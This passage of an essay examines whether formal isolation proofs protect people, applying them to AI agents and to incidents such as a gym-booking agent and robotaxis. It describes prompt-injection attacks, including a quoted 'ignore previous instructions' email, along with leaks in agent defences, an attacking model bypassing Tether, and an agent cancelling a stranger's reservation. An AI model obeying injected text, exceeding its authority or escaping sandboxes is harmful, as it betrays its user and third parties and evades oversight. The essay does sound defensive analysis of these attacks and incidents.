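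The Red Team was a small group of skilled people who had six weeks in 2017 to look for flaws. AI tools can now find and confirm vulnerabilities in consumer robots within hours, so a repeat of the HACMS tests could search far more of the unverified code and the radio protocols than the Red Team did. The proofs give good reason to expect that such tools would find little in the verified parts of seL4, but the flaws the Red Team reported at the end were outside those parts.

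### What the tests left out

Tests are most useful when they check a proof's assumptions, but the HACMS tests shared some of those assumptions. Both the proofs and the tests assumed that the hardware was correct, so both could have missed a fault in the processor's memory protection.

The program also did not assess whether a vehicle's job was safe for people on the ground. If the Red Team had flown the helicopter into a building, that would have counted as a successful attack, but the aircraft would have met its security requirements if it had made the same flight on an authorized operator's orders.

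An attacker could also do harm through the permitted channel from the camera's partition to the mission manager. Sending plausible but false coordinates through it might make the helicopter circle the wrong place, even if every partition boundary stayed intact.

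## Proofs and trials of these properties in AI agent software

The rebuilt helicopter kept one channel from untrusted software into its mission manager, and engineers who understood cameras wrote the checks on it. Software built around a language model has many more such channels, because much of its work is reading text that strangers wrote. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that search the web, read a mailbox, send a message or move money. In the usual design, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), an ordinary program sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools. The model replies with text for the user or with a request to call a tool. If it requests a tool, the program calls the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything to the model again.

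The model receives the user's instructions and the tools' results as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell instructions from data. Anyone who can place text where the agent will read it can therefore try to give it instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of recent emails about a project, and one of those emails contains instructions for the agent to ignore its previous instructions and forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. If the model obeys, the program sends the message with the user's authority, so the attacker doesn't need to exploit a memory error or guess a password.

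Developers train models to resist such text and add filters to detect it. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, call this an arms race, in which attackers find a new way around every detector. Information-flow control instead labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness according to its source, then blocks flows that the labels forbid, whatever the text contains.

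### An email assistant reads a web page

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) sets out the simplest scheme, which labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and as public or secret. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to read a conference's web page and email a summary to Dana, the user's manager. The page contains a hidden instruction for AI assistants to send the user's latest emails to an outside address.

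1. The conversation contains only the user's request, so its label is trusted.
2. The agent fetches the page. Anyone could have written it, so the tool labels it untrusted.
3. The program adds the page to the conversation. Trusted combined with untrusted gives untrusted, so the conversation becomes untrusted, along with everything the model writes from then on.
4. The model follows the hidden line and requests an email to the outside address.
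5. The program looks up the rule for sending email, which requires a trusted recipient. The model produced this address from an untrusted conversation, so the program refuses the call.

The program didn't need to determine whether the hidden line was malicious. But it would also block an email to Dana, because the model would have written her address after reading the page, and the program can't trace which words influenced which.

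The remedy is to keep the page out of the conversation. The program stores the page in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The only other text the model receives is the user's request. The model issues a call to summarize the variable, then a call to email the summary to Dana. A second model, which has no tools, reads the page and writes the summary. The recipient is now trusted because it depends only on the user's request. The body of the email is untrusted, which the rule allows. Simon Willison proposed this division in 2023 as the dual-LLM pattern.

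*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) makes the same distinction within a single tool call. Untrusted text may not determine a protected field, such as the recipient, but the agent may copy that text into a field that is only data.

The remedy fails when the user wants an address that is on the page. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a three-line plan that reads the messages in a work channel, has the second model extract Bob's email address from them, and sends a message to that address. The plan does what the user asked, but anyone who can write in the channel can supply a different address. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an invoice that contains an attacker's account number. The agent saves the invoice's details on Monday, and on Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay it. A rule that requires a trusted account number stops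 this payment, but it also stops payment of every honest invoice that arrives the same way.

### CaMeL and FIDES

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) uses the dual-LLM pattern. As Nikolaou and colleagues describe it, a planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts values from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. The tags are called capabilities, but they differ from seL4's capabilities, which confer rights on whoever holds them. Before each tool call, a policy in the form of a Python function checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, also checks rules about the whole plan before any tool runs. If the plan breaks a rule, CaMeLoT returns an offending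 path so that the planning model can repair the plan.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary loop in which the model decides one step at a time. It hides a tool's result in a variable only when showing the result would change the conversation's label. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final answer work whatever the data is. A planner that only passes variables along can solve only these tasks, so it cannot complete the items due today in a to-do list, where the next step depends on what the list contains. For other tasks, FIDES can ask a quarantined model for an answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no.

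Both teams used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and a team chat. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 combinations of an ordinary task with a malicious one hidden in the data. Fixed checks on the simulated world, such as whether money moved, determine success. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in the benchmark. Under the same policy checks, it completed on average 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. Without policy checks, some attacks succeeded against every planner that Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES.

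CaMeL has no proof, and Garby and colleagues found two ways to leak information through it. In their first example, a program must not reveal whether a bank balance exceeds some threshold. It sets two variables, *tmp* and *rich*, to true. If the balance is above the threshold, it sets *tmp* to false. If *tmp* is still true, it sets *rich* to false. If *rich* is still true, it sends an email. When the balance is high, *tmp* becomes false and is labeled secret, and the program skips the line that would change *rich*. CaMeL raises a variable's label only when an assignment runs, so *rich* remains public and the email goes out. Nothing in the record of this run looks wrong, because the secret determined which line did not run, and this is why noninterference is a claim about several runs.

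The other leak is in the loop that retries a failed plan, which CaMeL does not track. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so the outcome can reveal one bit of it. An attacker who can make the loop repeat may recover the whole secret one bit at a time.

FIDES has a theorem, but Garby and colleagues point out that it covers one fixed agent loop and assumes the model always gives the same answer to the same input. Its guarantee about secrets also covers only direct copying, not a secret that determines which action the agent takes, as in the bank example.

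### What the checks cost

Several teams have measured the same software with its policy checks off and on. TypeGuard, listed in the table, enforces similar rules through Haskell's type system. SPA, by Girrens and Wang, writes a complete plan before any tool runs and keeps the labels on results that it saves for later requests.

| System and tasks | Tasks completed, checks off | Tasks completed, checks on | Source |
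|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, banking, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% | Garby and colleagues |
| CaMeL, banking, MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 37.5% | Garby and colleagues |
| TypeGuard, team chat | 71.4% | 38.1% | TypeGuard's developers, quoted by Garby and colleagues |
| SPA, AgentDojo | 53.0% | 29.0% | Girrens and Wang |
| SPA, linked requests | 62.5% | 35.3% | Girrens and Wang |

With the checks on, each system completed 43% to 47% fewer tasks. Successful attacks on SPA fell to zero on AgentDojo and to 0.2% on the linked requests. The checks could prevent few attacks in the reruns of CaMeL. Even without them, CaMeL with GPT-5.2 resisted the attack in 239 of the 240 attacked runs that finished, partly because CaMeL's plan often contains no step that could carry out the attack. Newer models have also learned to ignore AgentDojo's stock injections, and *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) left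 the benchmark out of its evaluation because undefended frontier models already resisted it completely. Zero successful attacks on AgentDojo is therefore weak evidence that a new defense works, and the theorems matter more.

The drawback comes partly from label creep, in which labels only become more restrictive, until much of the system counts as secret or untrusted. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated groups of agents that exchange results, without running any language model. They counted the share of tool calls that introduced a secret label or ran under one. Spreading the work over more agents lowered this share, and so did connecting the agents more densely, because results no longer passed through agents that had no use for them. But more connections mean more channels to monitor, and the secret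 label still spread when every pair of agents that needed to exchange results could do so directly. Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone can't remove the need for someone to lower labels.

### Noninterference for a program that answers at random

A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so two runs that differ only in a secret can produce different public outputs even if the secret had no effect. Because comparing individual runs therefore doesn't work, Garby and colleagues compare probabilities instead. They designed the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents in which every value and conversation has a label.

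A run may also fail to finish, for instance because a label check stops it, and whether it stops may depend on a secret. Like most work on information flow, the definition tolerates this leak. Take two starting situations that look the same to an observer, and let μ and ν be the probabilities of what the observer sees in each. Each set of probabilities adds up to at most 1, and the shortfall is the chance that the run does not finish. The two are compatible if a third set ω, also adding up to at most 1, satisfies

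μ(o) ≤ ω(o) and ν(o) ≤ ω(o), for every output o

For example, suppose that with one secret an agent answers "yes" with probability 0.5, answers "no" with probability 0.3 and stops without answering with probability 0.2. With another secret, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The larger values for each answer add up to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the two distributions are compatible, and stopping at different points could explain the difference. If the agent instead answered "yes" with probability 0.4 and "no" with probability 0.6 under the second secret, the larger values would add up to 1.1, so no ω would exist and the answers would reveal something about the secret. When both runs always finish, compatible probabilities must be equal.

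Garby and colleagues proved that every program in the calculus meets this condition for every observer, including programs that run code the model has just written. The proof uses a modified way of running programs that replaces a computation with a dummy value as soon as its label becomes invisible to the observer. The modified run gives the same probabilities in both situations because it never uses anything the observer can't see. These probabilities are at least as large as those of each real run, so they can serve as ω. The method resembles the purge in the classical definition, which removes actions rather than computations.

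The rule has to cover the conversation itself. Suppose a program sends the model an instruction to remember that x is false, and then, only if a secret is true, sends another to set x to true. The answer to a later public question about x would reveal the secret. The interpreter therefore blocks a message to a public conversation when a secret determines whether the message is sent.

The researchers checked these proofs in Lean, a proof checker like Isabelle, which was used for seL4. The interpreter that calls the model is also a Lean program. Another theorem states that if the model's replies follow a fixed probability distribution for each conversation, the interpreter's outcomes have the probabilities that the definition assigns them. The tools are part of the program, so the theorems do not cover a real bank or mail server. As with seL4, someone also has to configure the system correctly,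 here by labelling data sources and putting checks on the sensitive tools.

To test the calculus, Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori. It tests and repairs its plan in a simulated environment, so no untrusted text can get into the repairs. They ran it on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, each with nine attacks, three times with each of three models. With GPT-5.2, its checks on and no attack, it completed 75% of the tasks. Attacks succeeded in two of the 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file.

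Randori can complete such tasks only because its plan may mark an untrusted value as trusted, a step called *endorse* in the calculus. Without that step, the rules blocked the fraudulent payment but also made the honest version of the task impossible. Garby and colleagues proved that endorsing untrusted data cannot weaken the guarantee about secrets. They give no such guarantee about payments, because endorsement weakens the protection that would have stopped the fraudulent one.

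### The model as a source of arbitrary actions

The seL4 proofs assume that all code outside the kernel is malicious. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) treat the language model the same way. They verified the framework, the ordinary software that turns a model's requests into actions, but not the model. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, they represent the model as a procedure with no body that may return any action of the permitted type. A proof must hold for every such action, so it can't depend on the model's capabilities or goals.

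The rules that fit this method are boundary-enforceable properties, meaning rules that a program can check on an agent's actions and the system's state without interpreting what the agent's words mean. Each is a condition

Π(s, a, e, s′)

on the state before an action, the action, the resulting event at the boundary and the state afterwards. "The agent reads only files in its workspace" is such a rule. The main theorem has two premises. An abstract model of the framework must satisfy the rule for every possible sequence of actions. And the framework must refine that model, as seL4's C code refines its specification, so that whenever a step of the model is safe, the matching step of the framework is safe too. Then the framework obeys the rule whatever chooses the actions.

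The conclusion applies to a running agent only if everything the agent can do to the outside world passes through the checked interface, an assumption Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. A bug in the Python runtime, or network access that bypasses the framework, would violate this assumption. The proof also establishes little if the interface is too broad. For example, if the agent may run any shell command, it can do almost anything through that one permitted action.

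Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a very small framework, using an interface with four kinds of action. The framework allows reads only inside the workspace, tool calls only from a list, and steps only up to a limit. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the compiled program recorded only the permitted ones. The tests did not measure how many useful tasks an agent could complete under these rules.

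Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, so Moon and Varshney had to guard against specifications that would be true of any program. The step that wrote the safety property normally could not see the framework's code, which kept it from restating what the code did. Each specification also had to be valid Dafny, and its proof had to fail both when most of its content was removed and when a model inserted a plausible mistake.

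These tests missed a failure in the specification for one of the two example agents, which retrieved documents. The template for safety rules had no field for this operation. When the specification writer could see the code, it noticed the mismatch and left the template's existing field empty. This made the safety rule trivially true, just as "every file on this list is in the workspace" is true of an empty list. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed all three tests even though it constrained nothing. When the writer could not see the code, it used the field to stand for the agent's actual operation, and the resulting rule did constrain something. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each safety rule applies to at least one reachable situation.

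### Getting past a refusal

In most of these systems a refused call fails, and because labels never become less restrictive, an agent that has read one untrusted page may be unable to do anything useful. APPA, by Kravchenko and colleagues, is meant to let the agent recover. The corresponding author works at Archestra and the team evaluated its own system, so the team had an interest in a good result.

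APPA's labels contain a set of permitted readers and a level of trust. Before a call, APPA computes the label that the conversation would have afterwards and checks the call against it. Suppose a tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single step. The conversation's current label doesn't yet reflect the ledger, so a check on that label would let the email out. Kravchenko and colleagues proved that no further reading can clear a refusal caused by a label, so when APPA refuses a call for this reason, it returns a list of possible remedies. The agent can complete a missing earlier step, apply a registered transformation such as removing personal details, or get approval for that exact call. It can also open a temporary copy of the conversation, read the risky material there and bring back only an answer in a fixed form.

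Another theorem states that a call failing a label requirement can go out only if it uses up an approval for that exact call, and that the approval changes no labels. Kravchenko and colleagues describe this as a guarantee of authorized and audited release, which is weaker than noninterference.

They ran 6,600 trials with three models on two benchmarks, an external one and their own, which simulates office work. In half the trials, the prompt encouraged the model to follow instructions embedded in what it read. APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark, and no attack succeeded in the 1,320 trials in which APPA was active. With permissive policies, the attacks succeeded in 30% to 39.5% of office trials. Much of the completed work depended on APPA's recovery features. In the office benchmark with one model, completion fell to 35% without the remedies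 and to 56.5% without the temporary copies, and no attack succeeded in either case.

No attack succeeded in the 1,320 trials. If the trials were independent, that would put the true attack rate below about 0.23% with 95% confidence, but they repeat only 44 task designs, so they support a much weaker claim about new situations. The team also reports that two setups based on FIDES completed only 36% to 46% of the office tasks and let 26% to 35% of attacks through. The team wrote those setups itself, and their policies lacked several rules that the tasks tested, such as those on exact recipients and the order of steps, so the comparison is better evidence about the policies than about FIDES.

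*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to agents that run shell commands, where the text of a command may not reveal what it will do. Tether, built mostly at Google DeepMind, runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, tracks which files and addresses it uses, and keeps the changes only if the policy allows them. If an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a sensitive file over it and tries to upload it again, Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, although the two commands are identical. The team proved in Lean that the policy maintains seven rules over command sequences of any length, including that data marked secret never leaves the machine. In tests, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly stopped 4.7% of harmless runs. The proof depends on Tether correctly identifying what each command did, which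 the team could only test. An attacking model got past an early version in 40% of attempts, partly through a file-linking mechanism that Tether did not track. After three rounds of fixes, none of its attempts succeeded.

Tether monitors one run at a time, so Sistla and colleagues state that it cannot guarantee noninterference.

### Who decides that a release is harmless

An assistant that never released anything derived from private data would be of little use, so a person or program has to decide which releases are acceptable. That decision usually depends on what the data means. In APPA, the approver can be a fixed rule, a person or another model. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that a model may approve the wrong release, but the policy limits in advance what each approver can permit.

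Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, show how hard it can be for an assistant to recognize a decision about sharing private information. They attacked personal assistants instructed to ask for consent before sharing it. In one attack, an outsider gives the assistant a shared page that mixes real and invented facts about someone and asks it to clean the page up. The assistant refuses to delete certain entries, and its refusals reveal which facts are real. Because it never writes anything private, it doesn't recognize the task as a request for information.

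FlowSeal, a defense by Shim and colleagues, intercepts every attempt to write or share. Fixed rules outside the conversation determine where the information is going and which private records it might depend on. No fixed rule can determine whether a proposed text reveals a record in different words, so FlowSeal uses a separate model to check for this. That model compares the records with the proposed output without seeing the conversation, which gives an attacker fewer ways to mislead it. FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of private items across the tests and completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best earlier defense. Shim and colleagues proved that protected data cannot flow to a less protected place except through a controlled release, which depends on the separate model's judgment. Their threat model excludes prompt injection.

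Some systems avoid asking anyone by releasing only small values. Garby and colleagues give an example in which a quarantined model sorts an email into one of n categories, and the program then treats the category as trusted and uses it as the subject of a reply. An attacker who wrote the email can influence only which category is chosen, which is at most log₂ n bits. This works well for subject lines, but a single bit is enough for an attacker if the value decides whether to issue a refund.

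A small release of secret data can also be dangerous. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) revisits Lampson's problem of a program that leaks its customer's data, but with communicating parties that plan together. They can reserve a tiny channel for a short, important fact, so a limit on how much information leaks need not limit the worst possible harm. One bit could reveal whether a company will accept a takeover offer, so deciding which bits are safe to release requires knowledge of companies.

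### What lies outside the properties

Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, non-deception and non-manipulation from the scope of their method because judging them requires interpreting the model's output. They propose using the method alongside training, sandboxes and other safeguards. Their examples of what it can prevent are all actions at a boundary: unauthorized network access, theft of model weights, irreversible payments, and tampering with monitoring systems.

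Other authors describe similar limits for different kinds of agent. Santos-Grueiro notes that a software patch can be wrong even when every protected field in the call that applies it has proper authority. Garby and colleagues write that information-flow control can't catch the fraudulent payment file, because only someone who reads the file and finds it suspicious could stop the payment. They add that the evaluations of CaMeL and FIDES ran into cases of the same kind. Costa and colleagues point out that even when all its data is trusted, a model can misunderstand the user, with consequences like those of an attack.

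Sistla and colleagues estimated that, in 28.2% of runs in one of the two coding benchmarks they used for Tether and 22.1% in the other, understanding what the agent had done required reading the content, such as when it made a malicious change to a file it had permission to edit. They conclude that no formal monitor could handle those runs.

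## What accidents and agent incidents show about isolation

Tether's developers tested it on benchmarks, where the tasks are known in advance. Accidents and reported incidents are messier evidence, but they involve real people and can show what kind of rule was missing. The questions for each case below are whether it broke an isolation property, at which boundary, and what rule would have prevented the harm. They are easy to answer for the Jeep attack, where nothing separated the radio from the transmission and a rule keeping them apart would have stopped the attackers.

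### A stranger's place on a gym's waiting list

On August 10, 2026, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that an AI agent had removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. Its reporter, Cam Wilson, spoke to the agent's user, whom the report calls Andrew. Andrew was running OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, on Anthropic's Claude, and had asked it to book him into a popular morning class. The agent found that the gym's software accepted reservations well beyond the permitted period, weeks ahead according to Cyber Daily's *Fitness phreak* (2026) and months ahead according to Sharma's *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (2026).

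Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class, and he asked whether the agent could move him up. The agent tried cancelling the first person's reservation, and the gym's server accepted the request, which moved Andrew up to third. The agent told him, "The API has zero authorisation checks on cancelling other people's reservations." (An API is the interface through which programs send requests to a server.) Andrew told the agent to undo the change, but it could not, and the other customer would have had to rejoin at the back of the list.

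The agent reached the gym's server through an interface that was open to it, and no one reported that it broke out of anything. CoSAI (2026), a post by an industry coalition on AI security, concludes that no isolation boundary would have stopped the agent, because its authority limited the kinds of request it could send but not whose reservation it could act on.

That is right about a sandbox around the agent, but isolation could still have helped somewhere else. The gym's server holds many customers' reservations, much as a kernel looks after many partitions' memory. Rushby's integrity condition carries over with different nouns:

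if a request from customer c changes reservation b, then c has the right to change b

An ordinary customer should be able to cancel only their own reservations, but the server in effect let any customer cancel anyone's. The condition held for the policy the server enforced but failed for the policy the gym presumably wanted. The enforced policy was like a policy graph with an arrow from every box to every other.

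A check at the server would have stopped the cancellation, whatever the agent was trying to achieve. But the general form of the rule doesn't determine who owns a reservation, so whoever wrote the check would have needed to know how gyms handle bookings. Staff must be able to cancel anybody's reservation, and a parent may book for a child. When one customer drops out, everyone behind them moves up, so even a legitimate cancellation changes other people's positions.

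Andrew could also have set a rule on his side that refused to cancel any reservation not on a list of his own. That would be a boundary-enforceable property, but he would need a separate rule for every service the agent used, each able to recognize that service's requests. CoSAI proposes putting the limits into the agent's credential, including whose resources it may act on and up to what amount. Something then has to check those limits on every request, and a gym whose server never checked whether a reservation belonged to the customer cancelling it might not check them either.

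ASD (2026), a statement that the Australian government's cyber security agency published the day after the ABC's report, recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, especially those that may affect other users. Such a review might have worked if the agent had shown Andrew the request before sending it. ASD also advises software developers to authenticate their users. Authentication establishes who is making a request, but that is not enough if the server correctly identifies Andrew and still cancels a stranger's place.

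The evidence for all of this is thin, since it comes from Andrew and the messages he shared with the ABC. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that he works for a company that sells AI products, and that many people doubted his story for that reason. The company that runs the booking software declined to comment on specific security matters. The accounts differ on how much Andrew prompted the agent. CoSAI calls the cancellation unprompted, but Information Age and Sharma write that he had asked about moving up the list. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, said that the latest models from the top companies usually refuse to do such things, and nobody has specified which model Andrew used. Still, the story is plausible, because failing to check who owns a record is a familiar server flaw.

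Andrew's agent did not need to break through any isolation, so a kernel with proved isolation would have left the gym's waiting list just as exposed. But *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems* (Kovacs, 2026) and *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) report that other AI agents broke through ordinary operating-system kernels and virtual machines in 2026. Nobody can therefore take isolation for granted unless someone has proved it.

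### A test car that stayed on its route

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. No attacker was involved. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

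Uber's system could start only on routes that the company had mapped in advance, and it continually compared its surroundings with the map to keep the car from straying. That night the car was on one of those routes, which Uber's cars had driven about 50,000 times, so a geofence like the one on the HACMS helicopter would not have intervened. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

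Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. Over the next few seconds, the software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It predicted where an object would go partly from where it had been, but it discarded this history whenever the classification changed. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

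About 1.2 seconds before impact, with about 22 meters left, the software determined that she was in the car's path. According to the police, the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 43 mph in about 21 meters, not counting the time the brakes need to take hold. Uber had limited automatic braking to 0.71 g, at which the car needs about 27 meters. So by then the brakes could hardly have prevented the collision, and the software's most important failure was not predicting her path earlier.

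Uber's design also limited emergency braking. The system held off braking for one second because the company feared violent reactions to false alarms. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision, the system was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the severity. Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to handle such situations. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

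The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and none of these causes is a failure of isolation.

The one decision about separating components made the car less safe. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to choose between their commands. Cutting Volvo's system off from the brakes removed the conflict, but also a safeguard. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph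 in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, so the real system might have done worse. Still, it would probably have been safer to keep the connection and add a rule for which command takes priority, as the HACMS researchers did with a geofence that could override other commands.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its classification changed and to allow hard braking to soften a collision. It also restored Volvo's braking. These changes required engineers who understood roads and pedestrians. Uber's operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing between crosswalks, and their training covered this, so the company knew about a hazard that its software did not handle.

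### Robotaxis, a school bus and a child

More recently, the NTSB published preliminary accounts of two January 2026 incidents involving Waymo, Alphabet's driverless robotaxi company. The accounts give the facts but do not determine the probable cause.

On January 12, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, came upon a school bus that had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved, and there was no crash.

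Nothing in the account suggests that anyone forged the answer. It came from a person whose job was to give it, through a channel Waymo had set up for the purpose. The HACMS team proved that its quadcopter would act on every valid message that reached it. The Waymo vehicle passed the bus because it acted on a valid message.

Texas law already requires drivers to stop for such a bus and remain stopped. But software that enforces this rule has to determine whether a vehicle is a school bus with active signals, which is the question the car's software had sent to the assistant. Waymo could program its cars to stay stopped whenever their own cameras detect an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant answers, but enforcement would then depend on the cameras and the software that interprets their images.

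The Austin incident was one of several, and a software update seems not to have ended the problem. NHTSA had opened an inquiry in October 2025 after a Waymo stopped for a bus, then drove around its front and down its whole left side while students were getting off. In December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the update was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished updating the affected vehicles. NHTSA has not yet concluded that the update failed.

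The other incident happened on January 23 in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a nine-year-old who got out of a car in a queue near an elementary school and crossed quickly in front of it, between two stopped vehicles. A Waymo coming the other way at 17 mph braked but hit the child, who reported minor injuries.

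The speed limit there was 25 mph, and a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. A program can enforce a speed limit from the car's position and speed alone, without recognizing a child, so a longer 15 mph zone would have been easy to enforce. But it would have slowed this car by only 2 mph, which might not have helped much. NHTSA notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. A better rule might lower the speed in such surroundings, but the software would have to recognize them.

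Even a rule purely about location needs updating. A geofence can keep a car off a closed ramp only if someone has entered the closure in its map. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that cars had driven past signs announcing closed ramps.

### A wrong answer from an airline's chatbot

A chatbot can also harm someone just by answering a question. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided such a case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot answered that a customer could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. A page linked in the same answer gave the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications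 after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and Air Canada refused the refund.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt, and that Moffatt could have found the right information on the linked page. The tribunal disagreed and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. Air Canada did not explain to the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have been a language model.

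The chatbot broke no isolation property. It revealed no secret, altered no record, and answered Moffatt through the window the airline provided for such answers. The harm came from the answer misstating the airline's policy.

A program could enforce a narrower rule that the chatbot may only display passages copied word for word from approved pages. The check only has to compare text, and it would have blocked the false answer. But a correct passage can still mislead someone if it answers a different question, and the chatbot would be little more useful to customers than a search box. The loss in this case was small and easy to calculate. It is much harder to establish what a conversation caused when people blame a chatbot for an injury or a death.

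### What a handful of cases cannot show

| Case | Did it break an isolation property? | Boundary that mattered | Rule that would have prevented the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym waiting list, 2026 | Not around the agent. Between customers, the server enforced none | The gym's server | Customers may cancel only their own reservations |
| Uber test car, Tempe, 2018 | No | The software that turned sensor data into predictions | Keep an object's history when its classification changes, and brake early for anything heading into the car's path |
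| Waymo and school bus, Austin, 2026 | None reported | The permitted channel from the remote assistant | Stay stopped while the stop arms are out |
| Waymo and child, Santa Monica, 2026 | None reported | The road beside the stopped cars | Not yet clear, perhaps a lower speed in such places |
| Air Canada's chatbot, 2022 | No | The chat window | Give no answer that contradicts the fare policy |

These cases show that people can be harmed while isolation holds. They don't show how often, because the list includes only cases that somebody noticed and wrote up. Attacks that a kernel stops rarely make the news, so the list also makes isolation look less useful than it is. Other failures go unnoticed. CoSAI reports that Anthropic discovered only by reviewing 141,006 past runs that its models had broken into real organizations during testing, and the organizations had not noticed either.

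An incident rate requires a count of incidents and a count of opportunities for them. Robotaxis come closest to having both. NHTSA recorded that Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and were adding about two million a week, but it is not obvious which incidents to count. Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) describes an investigation that started from 22 reports, 17 of them collisions, and that NHTSA closed after 14 months without further action.

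Past incidents can also be a misleading guide to future ones. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. That record would have drawn attention to other drivers rather than to the failure in Tempe, where the software kept reclassifying a pedestrian.

For AI agents, there is no count of opportunities for an incident. The gym case appears in a public list of incidents as OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026). The entry is labelled as AI-generated text, and it presents one user's account to the ABC as fact. A count of such entries measures press coverage as much as agents' behavior. Andrew's request was one of an unknown number that agents sent to booking systems that month, and nobody has checked how many of the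 others made a stranger lose their place.

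## Whether harm to people can be stated as an isolation property

Integrity and noninterference theorems have a fixed form, and that form alone determines which conclusions about people could follow from them. Part of the question about harm can therefore be settled without counting incidents.

### The same proof for an empty field and a crowd

Suppose a small delivery drone's computer has two partitions. One contains an AI planner, an unverified neural network that chooses the route. The other contains the flight software, which runs the motors. The planner has to send waypoints, so the policy has an arrow from the planner to the flight software. Suppose also that the kernel's proofs hold and that the policy describes the running system correctly.

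Planner A sends the coordinates of an empty field, and the drone lands there. Planner B sends the coordinates of a crowded square, and the drone lands on people. The kernel's theorem covers both, because it holds whatever program runs in the partition:

Secure(x), for every program x in the planner's partition

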